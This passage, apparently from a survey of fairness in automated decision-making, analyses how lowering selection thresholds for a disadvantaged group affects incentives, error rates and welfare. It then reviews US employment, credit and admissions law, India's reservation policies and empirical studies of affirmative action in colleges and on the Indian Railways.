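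The same quota can also have a good outcome. If employers expect 70% of L to be trained and workers expect to face the same standard as H, both expectations come true and the quota no longer constrains anyone. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, call this outcome benign and the other patronising. Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can lead employers to believe, correctly, that two equally endowed groups are unequally productive.

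Equal opportunity works differently from the quota in this example. The employer hires every trained worker in H, so it must do the same in L. That means hiring people in L with unclear results but not those who clearly fail. Training is then worth 70 in L, and 70% of the group trains. Once they have trained, the employer would hire people with unclear results anyway, so the government could withdraw the rule.

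The difference arises because the reward for qualifying is proportional to the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In the lender's table, that gap is 49 points in H and only 18 in L at the common threshold. Lowering L's threshold to 0.5 widens L's gap to 39 points, which strengthens the incentive to become a reliable borrower. Lowering it further, until everyone gets a loan, would reduce the gap and the incentive to zero.

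If scores are calibrated, lowering a group's threshold strengthens the incentive to qualify until the threshold reaches the group's base rate, which is 0.371 in L, and weakens it after that. This is because accepting one more person with score s from a group with base rate p raises the TPR in proportion to s/p and the FPR in proportion to (1 − s)/(1 − p). The TPR therefore rises more than the FPR if s is above p and less if s is below it. This result assumes that people know the rule, care only about being selected and would get scores like those of the people who already qualify.

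Hiring rules can change behaviour quickly in the laboratory. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, set up a small labour market in which firms came to discriminate, then paid firms to hire the workers they had been avoiding. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. A harder test of the theory is whether hiring stays equal after the payments end, because only then must beliefs or skills have changed.

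A temporary rule that covers only part of a career may also be enough. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) describes a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which employers of temporary workers must favour the disadvantaged group, while employers of permanent workers hire as they like. The temporary jobs are meant to make the group's members more employable. Any such change takes time because a new generation has to notice the opportunity and invest in response before entering the job market.

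### Later employers and later generations

*Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models students from college admission to their first job. The college admits students by exam score. The employer sees each graduate's grade and group, knows the admission threshold for that group, and hires anyone whose expected ability exceeds the cost of hiring. The exam and the grades are unbiased but noisy measures of ability. The model assumes that college adds nothing to ability.

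A common admission threshold does not lead employers to treat graduates of both groups equally. Suppose that average ability is 0 in H and −1 in L, and that all the variances are 1 in both groups. If the college admits everyone with an exam score of at least 1, then by the paper's formula an employer who sees a grade of 1 expects an ability of 0.94 from a graduate in H and 0.56 from one in L. If the college lowers L's threshold to 0, the expected ability of the graduate in L drops to 0.33, because admission is now weaker evidence of ability. The college would have to raise L's threshold to about 2.35 for the employer to treat that grade alike in both groups.

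A lower admission threshold can weaken the signal a degree sends to employers, which hurts members of L who would have got in anyway. Kannan and colleagues show that a college that knows the employer's exact hiring cost can always set separate thresholds for the two groups so that the employer requires the same grades from everyone. If hiring costs vary and grades carry information, no pair of thresholds can do this. Nor can any pair give equally able people in both groups the same chance of being admitted and then hired, unless the college admits nobody.

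A very selective college can meet both aims by withholding grades and setting a common threshold high enough that employers hire all its graduates. Kannan and colleagues point out that some top business schools do withhold grades. Their negative results also depend on the assumption that college teaches nothing of value to employers. If teaching raised the ability of the extra students from L, the employer would have less reason to discount their degrees.

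*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) models how requiring demographic parity affects groups' base rates over many rounds of selection. In the model, the institution knows exactly who is qualified. Without the parity requirement, it selects everyone who is qualified and nobody else, so equal opportunity already holds. Each group's next base rate depends on its current one and on how many qualified and unqualified members the institution selected.

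The lender can comply by rejecting qualified people in H or by accepting unqualified people in L. At the lender's prices, rejecting people in H is cheaper if H makes up less than 60% of the applicants. With base rates of 56% in H and 37.1% in L, the lender would then refuse about a third of H's qualified members. If H made up 60% or more of the applicants, the lender would instead accept 30% of L's unqualified members.

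If people respond only to the reward for qualifying, rejecting qualified people from H weakens that reward in H, and accepting more people from L weakens it in L. Rejecting qualified people could then equalise the groups by leading fewer people in H to qualify. If people respond to seeing members of their own group succeed, accepting more people from L could lead more of L to qualify. Mouzannar and colleagues do not assume a particular response, and they find conditions for each outcome. Sometimes the groups converge without any rule, and demographic parity can then keep them apart. In cases they consider more realistic, the groups do not converge by themselves. Parity can then equalise them, either with both better qualified than before or at a worse level than they would otherwise have reached.

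### Limiting the harm from wrong selections

Several of these problems come from moving a threshold too far, and an institution can instead close only part of the gap. Liu and colleagues show that a bank which pays a penalty for unequal TPRs will choose a policy between profit maximisation and full equality. They also suggest dropping the comparison with H and setting L's threshold to raise L's credit scores as much as possible within a fixed budget. In the original example, where a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, the lender would make no extra loans under this method. If a default lowered the score by 50 points and the lender had a budget of 100 units, it would make 200 extra loans at 0.5, and L's TPR would rise from 22% to 49%. The method needs a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to get than a forecast of repayment.

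A lender can also start with smaller loans. Suppose it offers the 370 applicants with a 0.5 chance of repaying a loan one-fifth of the usual size, then offers a full loan to the 185 who repay. It loses 37 units in the first round instead of 185, and recovers them in the second if at least 64% of those 185 people repay the full loan. For borrowers, a small first loan helps only if defaulting on it does less damage than defaulting on a large one. Starting small also delays equal opportunity, because L's qualified members at first get smaller loans than H's.

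Support after selection could directly raise the repayment rate. If budgeting help or flexible payments raised it from 50% to 60% among the extra borrowers, the lender would break even on them, not counting the cost of the support. At 67%, their average credit score would stop falling. A college could offer tutoring to students it admits below its usual threshold.

Being wrongly selected harms people in some settings but not in others. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) compare three invented cases using a measure of social welfare that can give extra weight to people who are worse off. For job interviews and university places, they assume that everyone selected gains something. If capacity allows and the weight on the worse-off is large enough, the best policy selects the entire disadvantaged group. For mortgages, they assume that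 a third of the group would be harmed, for example through eviction after a default. The best policy then never selects more than two-thirds of the group, whatever the weight on the worse-off.

The harm can also fall on someone else, such as the victim of a defendant whom a court wrongly releases. Liu and colleagues' worry about over-selection therefore applies most directly to loans and other commitments where failure leaves the person selected worse off.

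## How lower thresholds relate to affirmative action

In 1961, President Kennedy ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" to ensure they treated workers without regard to race. The term now covers policies that deliberately raise the chances of a disadvantaged or under-represented group, and Reich applies it to lower thresholds for L. A lender that equalises the TPRs might object that it favours nobody and only wants good borrowers in both groups to have the same chance of a loan. The label matters because US law restricts affirmative action by race and has banned separate test cutoffs in hiring since 1991.

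### Aims, baselines and stopping points

Affirmative action can serve several aims, and each implies a different answer to how far an institution should lower L's threshold.

| Policy | Aim | What it compares | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | A mix of backgrounds that benefits everyone selected | L's numbers with those a varied class or workforce needs | Where the institution judges the mix sufficient |
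| Redress | Making up for past exclusion | L's position with what it would have been otherwise | When the disadvantage is gone |
| Proportional numbers | A fair share for each group | L's share of the selected with its share of the applicants or the public | When the shares match |
| Equal opportunity | Equal chances for people who would turn out well | L's TPR with H's | When the TPRs match |

When the lender lowers L's threshold to 0.5, L gets 470 loans and the TPRs match, so equal opportunity requires nothing more. Making L's share of the loans match its share of the applicants would take another 30 loans. A policy of redress depends on why L's base rate is lower. If the cause was past exclusion from good jobs, the lender might owe L more than 470 loans, but if L's members were younger, it might owe them no redress.

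Equal opportunity can also work against L, as in the earlier case where better data raised L's TPR above H's. In that case, a lender aiming for proportional numbers would still have to make 100 more loans in L, while one aiming for equal TPRs might make fewer.

### Outreach, tie-breaks, bonus points, quotas and separate cutoffs

Institutions can pursue any of these aims by several methods, and only some of them change the standard an applicant has to meet.

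*Outreach* changes who applies. If the lender advertised in L's neighbourhoods and attracted 50 more applicants with a score of 0.8, L's TPR at the common threshold would rise from 21.6% to 29.2%. Everyone would still face the same standard, and the new loans would be as safe as the old ones.

A *tie-break* favours L only among applicants with equal scores. Suppose a college with the lender's applicants had 300 places for the 600 people who score 0.8. A lottery would admit about 250 from H and 50 from L. If the college instead admitted everyone in L at that score, L would get 100 places and its TPR would double to 21.6%, while H's would fall from 35.7% to 28.6%. In both cases 80% of the students would be qualified, so the tie-break doesn't reduce accuracy. But it can't close the gap in TPR, because L has no more applicants with that score.

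Bonus points and separate cutoffs can be the same policy. Adding 0.3 to every score in L and requiring 0.8 from everyone selects the same people as setting a cutoff of 0.5 for L and 0.8 for everyone else. A bonus fixes the size of the preference and lets L's share of the places vary from year to year.

A *quota* fixes the share and lets the cutoff vary. If the college had 600 places and reserved half for L, it would have to admit 200 people from L with a score of 0.5. L's TPR would then be 48.5%, against 42.9% for H, so the quota would admit more people from L than equal opportunity requires. An equal-opportunity rule fixes neither the share nor the bonus, and the institution has to recalculate its cutoffs whenever the applicants or the quality of prediction change.

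### Preference or error correction

People who describe the lower threshold as error correction point to the good borrowers whom the lender refuses. At the common threshold, it refuses 291 of L's 371 good borrowers and 160 of H's 560. These refusals are mistakes by the lender's own standard, since it would have profited from the loans. L has more of them because the lender can identify H's good borrowers more accurately from its data. Lowering L's threshold evens out the rates at which good borrowers are refused, and the size of the adjustment depends on how well the lender predicts repayment. With perfect prediction, equal opportunity would require no adjustment, while a quota based on each group's share of applicants still would.

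Critics reply that a calibrated score contains no error for a threshold to correct. After the change, the lender accepts 370 people in L with a score of 0.5 and refuses 200 people in H with the same score, 100 of whom would repay. As far as the lender can tell, all 570 are equally likely to repay, so only their group explains the different decisions. The lower threshold also doesn't single out the people the lender had wrongly refused, because it lets in as many bad borrowers as good ones and still excludes the 106 good borrowers in L who score 0.2.

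One side uses "error" to mean a decision that turns out wrong for a particular person, and the other uses it to mean a score that misstates people's chances. When a score is miscalibrated, both would call that an error. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a judge needs separate cutoffs to hold both sexes to the same standard of risk. The correction is complete once people at equal risk are treated equally, even if the TPRs still differ. If the score is calibrated, lowering L's threshold is better described as a preference than as a correction. Error rates set the size of that preference, but they don't settle whether it is justified.

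### The debate over employment tests

Psychologists worked through much of this argument by 1976. Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, treated a test as fair if its predictions were neither too high nor too low on average for any group, a standard close to calibration. Thorndike (1971), in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness*, pointed out that such a test can still select far fewer people from the lower-scoring group than could do the job. This happens when the groups differ more in test scores than in job performance. Thorndike proposed selecting from each group in proportion to its number of qualified people. Cole (1973), in *Bias in Selection*, instead proposed what is now called equal opportunity.

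Petersen and Novick (1976), in *An Evaluation of Some Models for Culture-Fair Selection*, objected that each standard can be restated in terms of rejection, and that the restated version sounds just as reasonable but gives a different answer. If it is fair to select from each group in proportion to its qualified members, it seems equally fair to reject from each group in proportion to its unqualified members. If people who would succeed deserve equal chances of selection, people who would fail seem to deserve equal chances of rejection. The table shows all four rules applied to the lender, with H kept at 500 loans and lots drawn among L's applicants at 0.5 where necessary.

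| Standard | Loans in L as first stated | Loans in L as restated for the rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike | 331 | 285 |
| Cole | 470 | 346 |

Petersen and Novick concluded that such standards are self-contradictory. They preferred that an institution state how much it values each outcome in each group and then choose the cutoffs with the highest expected value. The λ in the earlier derivation of the lender's thresholds can be read as the extra value the lender places on good loans in L.

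Their objection is strong against anyone who defends Cole's standard on the principle that people with the same outcome deserve the same chances, because that principle also covers people who would fail. It is weaker against someone concerned specifically with able workers who lose out. Being rejected harms an able applicant in a way that being hired usually does not harm an unsuitable one, so the two cases need not be treated alike. The choice between equalised odds and equal opportunity also depends on whether the two cases should be treated alike.

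### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service, which works with the states to match job-seekers with employers, used the General Aptitude Test Battery. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so referring applicants strictly in order of score would have given these groups few referrals. In 1981 the service therefore began to promote *within-group scoring*, also called race-norming. Each applicant received a percentile rank within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic, or everyone else), and the state referred applicants in order of that rank.

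The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the practice was illegal discrimination, and the dispute led to a study by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The resulting report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, found that the test did not generally underpredict Black workers' performance, but that its correlation with job performance was only about 0.3. A test that weak gives many able workers low scores, and able Black workers lost more referrals this way than able white workers because their group's average score was lower.

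The committee regarded these unequal false rejections as a scientific reason to adjust the scores. It considered within-group percentiles and "performance-based" scores, which are meant to give equally able workers in each group the same chance of referral. It also wanted employers to see an unadjusted estimate of how well each applicant would perform.

Reich's formula shows why the two adjustments gave similar results. At a correlation of 0.3, the test accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in performance. If the groups differ in performance only as much as the test predicts, equally able workers from the two groups will still differ in score, on average, by 91% of the gap between the groups' average scores. Performance-based scoring removes that 91%, and within-group scoring removes the whole gap.

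For example, suppose the average scores are one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between Black and white test-takers. Employers take the top fifth of group H, and "able" means performing better than H's average. If the distributions are normal, direct integration gives these results.

| Scoring | Able members of H referred | Able members of L referred | Share of L's referrals who are able |
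|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 27% | 6% | 65% |
| Within-group percentiles | 27% | 29% | 55% |

Within-group scoring is meant to equalize referral rates (demographic parity), and here it slightly overshoots equal opportunity. The overshoot is small only because the test is weak. With a correlation of 0.7, the expected scores of equally able workers would differ by 51% of the gap, and within-group scoring would overshoot by much more.

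An imprecise test wrongly rejects some low scorers in every group, and a low-scoring white applicant was about as likely to be capable as a Black applicant with the same score. The committee's argument from false rejections therefore supports an adjustment for Black applicants only if group averages matter in themselves, for instance because of the history of discrimination.

Congress ended the practice with section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

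### Employment law in the United States

The ban covers adjustments that would make predictions more accurate as well as those that equalise outcomes. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written test and a field test. The written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the reverse. If the city weighted the tests differently by race, it would break the law, however good its evidence that doing so improved predictions.

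Courts have applied the ban to several of the methods described above. In a case about Chicago firefighters, a federal appeals court said that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would be illegal race-norming. The same court allowed the city to group similar scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as tied, as long as the purpose was not to raise Black candidates' scores. Physical tests are an exception. Bent notes that another appeals court accepted a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it considered the two equally burdensome.

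Employers have also faced legal pressure in the other direction. Under *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Congress wrote it into employment law in the same 1991 Act that banned separate cutoffs, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts.

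Disparate-impact law does not require equal TPRs. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. L's rate at the common threshold is one-fifth of H's, so an employer with the lender's figures would have to show that its test measures what the job requires. A calibrated score would help show this. If the employer failed to show it, or if the plaintiff showed that a less exclusionary test would work as well, the employer could change the test but could not lower the cutoff for L alone.

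An employer that discards a test because of the racial pattern of its results can also break the law. New Haven discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams after white candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race. To justify discarding results, an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that keeping them would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability. The Court left employers freer to consider how a test will affect different groups while designing it.

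The federal government has since turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was enforcing an unconstitutional version of the doctrine. The office argued that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intentions. According to the National Law Review, it also rejected the EEOC's guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans.

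The EEOC has acted on this advice. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. In July it moved to end employers' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

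None of this repeals the statute. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue under federal or state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in employment, lending and education (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026).

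The two sides disagree about whether the doctrine helps or harms qualified people. The Justice Department is concerned that employers will hire by race to avoid being sued. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the doctrine protects qualified workers from automated screening tools that reject them for reasons unrelated to the job. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, regards it as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for such tools. The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to separate thresholds, because section 106 bans them either way.

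### Credit law and special purpose programmes

Lenders generally may not set thresholds by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has forbidden them to discriminate by sex and marital status since 1974, and by race, religion, national origin, age and some other characteristics since 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B, whose commentary bars credit-scoring systems from using any prohibited characteristic except age, and old age may never count against the applicant. A bank therefore could not apply the thresholds that Hardt and colleagues calculated for four racial groups, even those that only maximised profit.

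The Act makes one exception that resembles a lower threshold. A *special purpose credit programme* lends to a class of people whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Until July 2026, a commercial lender could design one for members of a particular race or sex. The lender needed a written plan and had to show that, under its usual standards, the class probably would not get such credit or would get it on worse terms. A lender could have used such a programme to lend to L's applicants at 0.5. But the test concerned access to credit, not error rates, so it did not require the lender to stop when the TPRs matched.

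The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, largely closed this route. Commercial programmes may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, though this ban does not apply to programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by federal or state law. Commercial programmes may use other protected characteristics, such as religion or marital status, only if the lender has evidence that *each* borrower would be refused the loan because of those characteristics without the programme. A gap in TPRs would not meet this requirement, because it describes groups rather than individual borrowers. In the lender's example, nobody in L is refused a loan because of their group, since people in H with the same score are refused too.

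The rule also removed the "effects test", Regulation B's version of disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike some other civil rights laws, contains no language about the effects of a practice, but acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s support the test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Court accepted such claims in 2015.

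A lender may still set a lower threshold for a group that the Act does not protect, such as the lower-income neighbourhoods in Meursault and colleagues' study or Reich's less-educated applicants. However, the new commentary forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies to intentionally help or hurt people because of a protected characteristic. The same neighbourhood threshold could therefore be legal if the bank meant to reach people on low incomes but illegal if it meant to reach Black borrowers.

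In June, the CFPB also withdrew its earlier advice on special purpose programmes, to avoid confusion with the new rule, Lee (2026) reported in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warned that courts might not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes. This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Consumer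 Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, describes the programmes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) as an important way to overcome past and present discrimination.

### College admissions after 2023

The Supreme Court restricted racial preferences in admissions in steps. In 1978 it struck down a quota of 16 places in 100 at a medical school in California but allowed colleges to consider race as one factor among many. In 2003 it rejected the University of Michigan's automatic bonus of 20 points, a fifth of the total that guaranteed admission, but upheld the law school's individual review of each applicant. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) effectively ended the use of race as a factor. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but only as evidence of their character or abilities.

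An equal-opportunity threshold would answer some of the Court's objections. The Court objected that Harvard's aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague to measure and that its programme had no logical end point. A gap in TPRs is measurable, and the adjustment ends when the gap closes. But the Court also held that race may never count against an applicant, and that favouring some applicants by race counts against others whenever places are limited. The college with 600 places would have to turn away about 180 people from H to equalise the TPRs, so a racial threshold would still fail on this ground.

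The decision concerns race, so colleges can still set lower thresholds for applicants from poor families or weak schools. Federal law also lets private colleges favour one sex in undergraduate admissions. In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A college that uses a common threshold therefore has less reason to fear federal action over the resulting gap between groups.

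### Three legal views of race-aware algorithms

Machine learning reopens some of these questions because a designer can use race in many ways besides setting a cutoff. Bent accepts that a model that uses race to offset unequal results may count as discriminatory treatment, and defends it as a form of affirmative action. The Supreme Court upheld employers' voluntary affirmative action plans in 1979 and 1987, and Bent argues that the law leaves similar room for algorithms. One obstacle is section 106, which would bar separate cutoffs if a hiring algorithm counts as an "employment related test". Bent treats whether it does as an open question.

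Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks this defence concedes too much. Designers make many choices in building a model, and equally accurate models may make different decisions about the same person, so no applicant is entitled to the results of one particular model. A designer who collects better data on Black applicants or redefines a badly chosen target therefore hasn't discriminated against anyone, and these steps need no special justification. Kim adds that the language of affirmative action is especially out of place in criminal justice, where the algorithms help to distribute punishments rather than opportunities.

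*Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) describes a conflict between two principles. *Anti-classification* forbids treating people differently by group, while *anti-subordination* calls for dismantling hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership. Because the law favors anti-classification, courts could permit biased algorithms and forbid the corrections. Xiang proposes to reconcile the two principles through causal inference. Since the law defines discrimination as a decision made *because of* race, designers could use data on race to find and remove its causal influence on the result.

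Under Bent's approach, the lender would have to justify a lower threshold for L in the way courts have required for affirmative action, which became harder after the Harvard decision. Kim's argument is less vulnerable to that decision, but it defends better data and models more strongly than separate cutoffs, which treat individuals differently by group. Xiang's approach would depend on why L's scores are lower. Equal opportunity does not take the reason into account, so it could require a larger or smaller adjustment than the one needed to cancel the influence of race.

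### A contrast from India

India's constitution expressly permits lower qualifying marks for some groups, a practice that section 106 forbids. Indian governments reserve public jobs for historically excluded castes and tribes, including 15% of central government posts for Scheduled Castes and 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled against lower qualifying marks for these groups in promotions. Parliament responded in 2000 with a constitutional amendment that allows "relaxation in qualifying marks in any examination" for reserved promotions.

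Separate cutoffs are therefore lawful in India, but their purpose is representation and redress. The reserved share determines how far the cutoff falls, subject to any minimum mark. The government does not have to estimate how many qualified candidates it rejects from each group, so if the lower cutoff equalised the TPRs, that would be a coincidence.

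## What happened where real admission schemes used lower cutoffs

India's caste quotas have run for decades, as did racial preferences at American colleges before the 2023 ruling, so researchers have been able to follow the people affected. Critics warn that people admitted below the usual cutoff may do badly, and that the people they displace may lose more than those admitted gain.

Poor average results don't establish the first cost. For example, the college with 600 places equalises the TPRs by admitting 280 people from L, 100 with a score of 0.8 and 180 with a score of 0.5. The pass rate among its L students falls from 80% to 61%, but the 100 have the same prospects as before, and the 180 may be better off than they would have been elsewhere. The *mismatch hypothesis* is that students who enter under a lower cutoff would do better at a less selective college, among classmates with similar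 preparation. To test it, researchers have to estimate how the same students would have done at such a college.

### Engineering colleges in India

In 1996 one Indian state filled most of its engineering places by ranking applicants within their caste group on an exam marked out of 900. It reserved 16% of these places for Scheduled Castes, 21% for Scheduled Tribes and 14% for Other Backward Classes, a broad category of less disadvantaged castes. *Affirmative action in education* (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2009) estimated the cutoffs at about 490 for upper castes, 419 for Other Backward Classes and 182 for Scheduled Castes. It left out Scheduled Tribes because most of those applicants got in.

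Eight to ten years after the exam, the researchers surveyed applicants and their parents and compared people above and below their own caste's cutoff. Some people above the cutoff turned down their place, so the researchers scaled up the income difference to estimate the effect of attending. In the lower castes, for example, scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of attending by 68 percentage points, so an income gap of 4,200 rupees a month between the two sides would imply a gain of about 6,200 rupees a month for each person who attended because they scored above the cutoff.

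| Comparison | Monthly gain from attending, lower castes (rupees) | Monthly gain from attending, upper castes (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| People who attended and people who did not | 2,700–3,100 | 3,700–5,300 |
| Above and below the caste's cutoff | 5,500–6,200 | 9,000–13,000 |
| The same, using only the middle half of scores | 4,100 (standard error 2,700) | 12,300 (standard error 8,500) |

According to the middle row, lower-caste students gained about $110 to $125 a month from engineering college, at the paper's exchange rate, despite their low exam scores. Upper-caste students gained more, so each place that moved from an upper-caste to a lower-caste applicant reduced the two applicants' combined income by roughly 3,400 to 6,800 rupees a month. If we treat the two samples as independent, neither estimate of this loss is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

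Giving a displaced applicant's place to a lower-caste student breaks even only if an extra rupee is worth 1.6 to 2.1 times as much to the student as to the applicant. The displaced applicants' parents earned 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the parents of those who took their places. If a rupee's value falls in proportion to family income, the exchange comes close to breaking even on the smaller estimate of the loss (1.6) but not on the larger one (2.1).

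The main weakness is that people above a cutoff have higher scores and might have earned more even without going to engineering college. The estimates in the last row of the table reduce this problem by excluding the highest and lowest scorers, but they are so imprecise that they are inconclusive. The researchers also reached only 721 of the 1,984 households they looked for, though they reached about the same share on both sides of the cutoffs. Some of the lower-caste gain may come from reserved government jobs rather than from what the students learned.

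The quotas helped lower-caste applicants from better-off families much more than those from poorer families, who gained very little from attending. The quotas also reduced the number of women admitted, because women made up about a quarter of the displaced applicants but only about a sixth of those who replaced them.

*Does Affirmative Action Work?* (Bagde, Epple and Taylor, 2016) examined a larger system of more than 200 engineering colleges, with quotas for both disadvantaged castes and women. The quotas raised college attendance in the targeted groups, particularly at the better colleges. According to Scroll.in, 26% of the men and 35% of the women from the most disadvantaged groups would not have been enrolled without the quotas.

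These students were less likely than others to graduate on time. To find out whether the quotas were responsible, the researchers used entrance, high-school and first-year exam results to separate the effect of admission priority from other differences between students. They found no statistically significant link between priority and on-time graduation, according to The Hindu's *Reservation in higher education works as intended*. They also estimated that priority improved the first-year results of students from Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Money troubles or family obligations could explain the lower rate of on-time graduation.

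This is good evidence against a large system-wide mismatch effect, but a non-significant result does not exclude a small effect. Bagde and colleagues also allow that mismatch may exist at the most elite colleges. At one elite engineering institution, minority students in more selective majors earned less than they would have in less selective ones, after adjusting for how students chose their majors.

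The Hindu reports that without the quotas, another 5,702 men from outside the reserved groups would have got in, an increase of about a third on the 16,487 who did. How much the men who missed out lost depends on where they went instead, which this count doesn't measure.

### Hiring preferences on the Indian Railways

When an employer lowers its hiring cutoff, customers and colleagues may suffer from poor work. Indian Railways, with about 1.4 million workers, applies the central government's quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. In 2003, the minimum exam score for its clerical, semi-skilled and unskilled jobs was 40% for unreserved posts and 25% for posts reserved for these groups.

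Deshpande and Weisskopf (2014), in *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?*, compared eight railway zones from 1980 to 2002. They estimated each zone's *total factor productivity*, meaning how much passenger and freight traffic it carried beyond what its staff, equipment and fuel would predict, and checked whether it was lower when Scheduled Castes and Tribes held more of the jobs. The administrative and professional grades provide the best test, because few members of these groups would have reached them without reservations.

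The researchers found no evidence of harm. In one of their preferred calculations, a one-percentage-point higher share of senior jobs was associated with about 0.9% more output from the same inputs. Another calculation, which allows for managers adjusting their inputs when they expect a good or bad year, put the figure at 0.3%, with a standard error of 0.8%. That estimate is compatible with a sizeable benefit or a sizeable loss, so the data are stronger evidence against a clear fall in productivity than for a gain.

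Nobody assigned workers to zones at random. Well-run zones might have filled more of their reserved posts, which would make the quotas look better than they were. Deshpande and Weisskopf think this unlikely, since national exams, vacancies, retirements and transfers largely determined who worked where. They also lacked zone-level data on punctuality and safety. Nationally, the accident rate fell as the share of senior jobs held by Scheduled Castes and Tribes rose, with a correlation of −0.93. But the railways were improving signals, tracks and crossings over the same years, so this correlation is weak evidence of the workers' effect on safety.

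If the result is right, one explanation is that exam scores predict performance in these jobs poorly, so a lower cutoff does little harm to performance. Deshpande and Weisskopf suggest others. Ordinary hiring may favour well-connected castes over better candidates, people who have to prove their critics wrong may work harder, and senior staff from marginalised communities may be better at managing workers from the same communities. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In teaching, Fairlie, Khanna and colleagues (2023) similarly found that lecturers hired through Indian quotas had weaker credentials but that their students earned slightly better grades.

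### Science degrees at the University of California

The University of California openly used separate cutoffs until the late 1990s. Berkeley, its most selective campus, ranked applicants on an index of high-school grades and test scores with a maximum of 8,000. One year, most applicants had to score above 7,150 to be guaranteed a place, but Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants only had to score above 6,500. Researchers on California call these three groups under-represented minorities, or minority students for short. Staff read the applications of those who fell somewhat short of the cutoffs. Proposition 209, which voters approved in 1996, ended the preferences for students entering from 1998.

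The case for mismatch is strongest in science, where later courses build on earlier ones and a student who falls behind may find it hard to catch up. *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz, 2016) covers students who entered the university between 1995 and 1997, before the ban. The table shows where those who had planned to major in science stood after five years.

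| Outcome after five years | Minority students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated in science | 24.6% | 43.9% |
| Graduated in another subject | 33.8% | 30.1% |
| Had not graduated from their campus | 41.6% | 26.0% |

Part of this gap reflects preparation before college. At Berkeley, the typical admitted minority student had grades and test scores at the 7th percentile of the other admitted students. To separate the effect of preparation from that of the campus, the researchers built a model in which a student's chance of finishing in science depends on both. They also accounted for where each student had applied and been accepted, since this provides information about ambition and ability that grades miss.

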